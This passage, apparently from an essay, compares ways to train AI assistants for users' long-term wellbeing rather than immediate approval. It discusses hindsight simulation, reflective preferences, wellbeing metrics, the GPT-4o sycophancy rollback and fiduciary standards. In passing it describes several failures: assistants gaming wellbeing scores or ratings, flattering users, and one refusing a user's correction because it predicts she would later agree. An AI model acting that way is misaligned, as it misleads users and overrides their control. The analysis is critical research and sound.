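4. The simulated shopper compares two such experiences and says which service was better.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons, much as in ordinary training on human feedback.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot can't change the simulated facts by misdescribing them. If the simulation wrongly shows that the television is 8K with probability e, the lie scores e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1 on average, which is worse than the 0 for telling the truth as long as e is below one half.

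When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings instead, simulated satisfaction rose during training, but the actual value of the purchases fell below zero. They then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the item.

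| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. This is good evidence that hindsight helps when people have a clear requirement and can check whether a product meets it. It is weaker evidence about wellbeing, because the researchers assigned the requirements and nobody had to live with the wrong television. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so if the chatbot had discouraged them from buying a suitable product, they never found out. People looking back can see how their choice turned out, but usually not how the alternative would have gone.

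The method could also penalise good advice that is usually unnecessary, such as the daily medicine reminder. In Liang and colleagues' theory, the system maximises the average value of outcomes, which favours the reminder. But in their experiments, the feedback from simulated shoppers records only which service they prefer, not by how much, and an objective fitted to that feedback could drop the reminder.

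### When the later judge has changed or misremembers

Liang and colleagues include the person's preferences in their definition of utility but treat them as fixed. Their theoretical argument therefore covers false predictions and not changes in what the person wants. This limitation hardly matters for televisions, but it matters for Bob, whose preferences change when a system converts him to conspiracy theories. If the simulated Bob's views change too, he will look back on his conversion and approve, as he did under the final objective. Keeping his original views in the simulation would protect him, but the same rule would keep Derek writing poetry that he hates. Adding a simulation therefore doesn't settle whether to rely on a person's original or changed preferences.

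People's preferences can change without anyone intending it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that preferences adapt to what is available. Someone whose adviser steered her into a dead-end job might come to expect little from work, and so report no regret.

People who judge an experience afterwards can also forget how it felt. The participants in the cold-water experiment had already been through both trials, yet most chose to repeat the one with more total pain. A system trained on those choices would learn to add a mildly painful ending to painful experiences.

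The timing of the question matters even when memory is accurate. If the streaming company asks the woman about an episode as the credits roll, she has had the pleasure but not yet the tiredness. If it asks the next morning, she is tired and may no longer care about last night's pleasure, so besides waiting, the company would need her to give that pleasure its proper weight.

Hindsight ratings drop the narrow constraint, because a later judgement can overrule what someone preferred throughout an experience. They rely on something like the strong broad constraint, with the latest judgement replacing the original choice. Using hindsight ratings seems most defensible when a person judges the outcome by a standard she already had when she asked for advice, as the shopper does.

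### Preferences on reflection

A system could predict what someone would want now if she had thought about it properly, instead of waiting for her later judgement. Paul Christiano has proposed AI systems that act on people's *short-term preferences-on-reflection*. These are the preferences a person would have, after thinking for a long time, about the near future, such as what an assistant should do in the next hour. They can still take the long term into account, since she can rank options for the next hour by their effects years later.

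Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* explains that when Christiano writes about preferences, he usually means someone's "actual" preferences, which may be quite different from her current choices and statements. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's plan for training AI systems with the help of earlier ones.) Her actual preferences might be the ones she would reach with plenty of time and helpful AI assistants, if that is a good way to find them.

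The proposal limits how much a system needs to know. It could have a poor idea of what makes a good life and still work out that its user doesn't want it to lie to her this afternoon. A system with a detailed but mistaken theory of her long-term good might decide that lying was worthwhile.

What the assistant should do about the late-night episode is less clear. If reflection leads the woman to weigh tomorrow as heavily as tonight, she will want to go to bed. But she could know exactly how tired she will be, think about it for as long as she likes, and still give tomorrow half as much weight as tonight, in which case she would want to watch. To predict that she would choose bed after reflection, the assistant needs an assumption about what good reflection does to present bias, which is part of what the proposal was supposed to settle.

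The result can also depend on when the reflection starts. Bob's original self and his converted self might disagree more after each had thought carefully, just as Aneri's informed preferences could differ before and after police training. A system that restarts the reflection from the person's current views at each step would resemble the myopic objective, but with reflective ratings instead of immediate ones. It would have no incentive to convert Bob for later gain, but if he had already been converted, it would start from his converted views.

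*List of resolved confusions about IDA* also points out that a system following Christiano's plan would try to satisfy several parties, including the user, the developer and perhaps law enforcement. Even a perfect prediction of what the user would conclude on reflection would therefore not be enough to determine what the system did.

A prediction of what someone would want on reflection is also hard to correct. Suppose an assistant blocks the television and the woman tells it to stop. It might understand that she currently wants to be able to overrule it, but refuse because it predicts that she would thank it after more thought. Dai's list describes this kind of failure, where a system resists correction because it has misjudged someone's "actual" preferences. She can't easily prove the assistant wrong, because she would have to reflect first, and reflecting might change what she wants.

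The company could ask her which of her preferences to act on. She would then do the reflecting herself, but she would still be answering at a particular time, which is why Bernheim and Rangel treat such an answer as just another choice. Asking more than once would help. If she says both at breakfast and at eleven, when the next episode is about to start, that she wants the company to stop after one, her answers agree and only her behaviour conflicts with them. If her answers change with the time of day, asking has not resolved the conflict.

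Edelman and colleagues object to attempts to repair preferences by excluding choices made under addiction, correcting for ignorance, or consulting people's preferences about their preferences, because someone has to decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and that can't be decided from preferences alone. This is a fair criticism of any claim that such repairs are neutral, but they can still be useful.

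Christiano's proposal drops both constraints as rules about actual choices, although a choice can still be evidence of what someone would want on reflection. Asking people what they endorse still keeps the narrow constraint, because the woman can endorse going to bed and admit that the hour itself would be better with the episode. The company relies on a broad constraint that applies to her considered answers instead of her nightly choices.

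### Measuring how people's lives go

Developers could also try to measure wellbeing directly instead of inferring it from preferences. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. It would be optional and meant for conversations about relationships, habits and difficult decisions. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks like coding, where people can usually tell quickly whether an answer is good.

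To find out whether the mode works, companies would contact willing users days or weeks after a conversation. They might ask whether users regret a decision, see their situation more clearly or have made progress towards their goals. Studies could also use existing questionnaires, such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people judge their lives as a whole.

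Because such results arrive late, Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, at increasing cost:

- *Markers in single replies*, such as whether a reply helps the user to tolerate uncertainty or to consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these markers predict better outcomes.
- *Predictions of the outcome*, from a model that estimates partway through a conversation how it will eventually turn out.
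- *Comparisons of whole conversations*, in which those that led to less regret or greater clarity count as better.

The predictions can spread credit for a late result over earlier replies. Suppose a follow-up gives a three-reply conversation a score of 6, and the predicted score was 0 at the start, 2 after the first reply and 5 after the second. If each reply is credited with the change in score that follows it, the replies get 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 6. If the predictions had been 4 and 1 instead of 2 and 5, the replies would have got 4, −3 and 5, which also add up to 6. Inaccurate predictions therefore slow learning but don't change which conversations score best, provided that the real follow-up eventually arrives. The predictions also don't help anyone decide what to ask in the follow-up.

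Denton and colleagues at Google want developers to track a wider range of effects, over periods from single conversations to years. They divide wellbeing into cognitive abilities, relationships, emotional life, and identity and agency. Users' reports may miss some of these effects. For example, students who rely on AI can overestimate how much they have learned, so a test of what they can do unaided would be better evidence of learning than their satisfaction. People's views of themselves can also drift towards a chatbot's personality without their noticing.

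Neither paper tests its proposal. Anderson and colleagues support theirs with evidence about flattery and the limited benefits of AI advice. Denton and colleagues review existing research on the effects of AI use. They acknowledge that diaries and long-running surveys are hard to scale up, that many things besides AI affect people's lives, and that results tend to arrive after developers have finished a model. They call for new methods to turn such evidence into training objectives, but don't provide a finished measure.

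Developers who measure wellbeing directly need neither constraint, because they no longer infer wellbeing from what people choose or prefer. However, asking about life satisfaction brings back something like the strong broad constraint, since a person's judgement on one afternoon stands for her whole life.

### Paternalism, error and gaming

A company that optimises for wellbeing might impose its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues respond that users should choose the mode and the assistant's role: a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. They also say the assistant should explain any disagreement briefly and let users overrule it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly distinguishes "consented guidance"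 from "technocratic imposition". The group wants people to be able to choose systems that support their long-term growth.

Consent is a good answer to the worry that someone else has chosen the standard, but people consent at a particular time. Suppose the woman selects the coach at breakfast. At eleven that night it suggests going to bed, and she switches to the concierge and asks for another episode. If she can always switch, the coach only advises her, and her preference at night still decides. If she can't, her choice in the morning overrides what she wants at night. Anderson and colleagues choose the first arrangement, which seems right for a general assistant, since it will sometimes be wrong about who needs sleep. But the coach then can't guarantee the outcomes it is meant to produce.

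Measurement error may be a bigger practical problem. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, flattery lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives by 0.19 points. If such ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a study needs roughly 440 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and about 44,000 per group for a difference one tenth as large. Large companies have that many users, but they would need to compare many changes to a model, each with a small effect.

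Missing replies can also bias the results. Suppose half of 100 users would rate their lives at 8 and half at 4, for an average of 6. If 40 of the unhappier users ignore the follow-up, the average among those who reply is 7.3. An update that drove unhappy people away could therefore look like an improvement.

Training an assistant on a wellbeing score favours anything that raises the score. The assistant could raise reported progress by steering people towards easier goals, or reduce regret by never mentioning the opportunities they missed. If the target is a marker such as inviting users to see another person's side, a system might just end every reply with such an invitation. Anderson and colleagues want to limit manipulation and unjustified agreement separately, so that a higher score can't make up for them. They also suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only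 once researchers have validated them. That order is sensible because a measure is more trustworthy when developers have not trained a system to do well on it. But even an evaluation can lose its value if a company keeps releasing whichever version scores best.

### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI said it changed how it used ratings after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. It reported that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's tests with small groups of users also relied on such ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

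Later that year, OpenAI wrote that it was working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT's answers benefit people in the long run, as well as whether they please them immediately. It also stated that ChatGPT should help people stay in control of their time and guide them through personal challenges without deciding for them. This makes long-term benefit an explicit aim, but OpenAI wrote about measuring it, which a company can do without training a model to increase it.

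Some of the measures are also indirect. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT will now remind users to take breaks in lengthy sessions*, OpenAI looks at whether people leave after doing what they came to do, and treats how often they return as a sign of value. The first measure improves on time spent because it doesn't reward keeping people in a conversation. But people may return either because the service helps them or because they have become dependent on it. Denton and colleagues warn of the same mistake in recommender systems, which moved from clicks to "long-term value" but then measured that value by whether users kept coming back.

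OpenAI has also worked with the MIT Media Lab on studies of how emotional use of ChatGPT affects people's wellbeing. They found that both the model's and the user's behaviour can influence social and emotional outcomes. Such research can inform how a company designs its models even if it doesn't train them on a wellbeing score.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its role, instead of treating preferences as the target, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A tutor and a shopping assistant would have different standards, even if they served the same person.

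They argue that much training already works this way. When developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, the raters judge how good it is *as* an answer from an assistant, rather than report what they want for themselves. Their comparisons are data about that standard. This avoids a problem with raters who choose for strangers, because a rater can recognise good advice without sharing the other person's preferences. It doesn't ensure that the standard is good or that raters apply it well.

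Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a general assistant on the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that what someone wants in one situation is what she wants in another. If a choice is hard and no option is clearly best, it helps her make an informed decision without trying to optimise her life. It looks beyond her immediate requests to her values, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also takes other people into account, so it may try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger.

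With Paul, the artist who might become a banker, the assistant wouldn't need to compare the artist's 0.3 with the banker's 1. It could describe both lives, point out that his values would probably change, and leave the decision to him. That seems better than acting on a doubtful calculation. But some decisions aren't left to the user. The streaming company has to decide whether the next episode starts automatically, and it can't tell from a standard that only requires respect for the viewer's values whether to follow the values she expresses at breakfast or those she expresses at night.

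Human professions have more detailed standards. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses *fiduciaries*, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who have a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people they serve. For example, a trustee who invests someone's money must follow accepted methods of managing risk, which lets the trustee act responsibly without predicting everything the beneficiary will want over forty years.

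In Benthall and Shekman's procedure for designing a fiduciary AI system, the designers first identify the context and the people the system should serve. They then assess those people's best interests, combining them if there are several people, and make the system loyal to those interests and careful in pursuing them. If someone's interests depend on preferences that change, assessing them raises the same difficulties as before. But loyalty adds a rule against putting the company's interests first, which the other proposals lack.

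Companies already train models to follow written standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out principles for its models and a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. Its stated goals are to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. The last goal is understandable for a company, but a fiduciary could not put it ahead of the interests of the person it serves. Written standards can reflect their author's interests as well as the user's, which is a good reason to want wider agreement on them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do.

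This approach drops both constraints as guides to how systems should act. It doesn't reject either as a claim about wellbeing, because a system can follow the standards of a good assistant without calculating how well its user's life is going.

### Recording why people want things

Edelman and colleagues think that a list of written principles, such as the Model Spec, has no fixed structure for representing what a value is or how one value supports another, so a system has to rely on its own interpretation in new situations. Preference rankings leave out even more. They can record that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so out of ambition or because of family pressure.

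They propose *thick models of value*, which would represent what people care about together with their reasons. A thick model might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or wants to be healthy so she can be there for her children. It would also limit what counts as a value, so that friendship could qualify but a craving couldn't. In one of their examples, an assistant asked about health works out that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

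This would help with the late-night episode. One night the woman might watch because the next episode started before she found the remote. Another night she might watch because she wanted to finish the series with a friend who was about to move abroad. Her viewing record would be the same for both nights. If the company knew her reasons, it could count the second night as part of a friendship without treating the first as evidence of what she values.

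Thick models drop the narrow constraint, at least as a strict rule, because a choice driven by a craving is not evidence of a person's values, even if it made the hour more pleasant. They keep a broad constraint on the values the person holds over time. But to decide what counts as a value, designers need the same kind of outside judgement that Edelman and colleagues criticise in attempts to repair preferences. Edelman and colleagues argue that it is better to make this judgement openly and build it into the model from the start, though they acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

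A person's reasons can also change. As an artist, Paul could explain why making something beautiful matters more than money, and as a banker he could explain just as sincerely why he was glad to have outgrown that view. A thick model would describe both outlooks far better than the numbers 0.3 and 1 do, but it would still need a rule for how much each should count.
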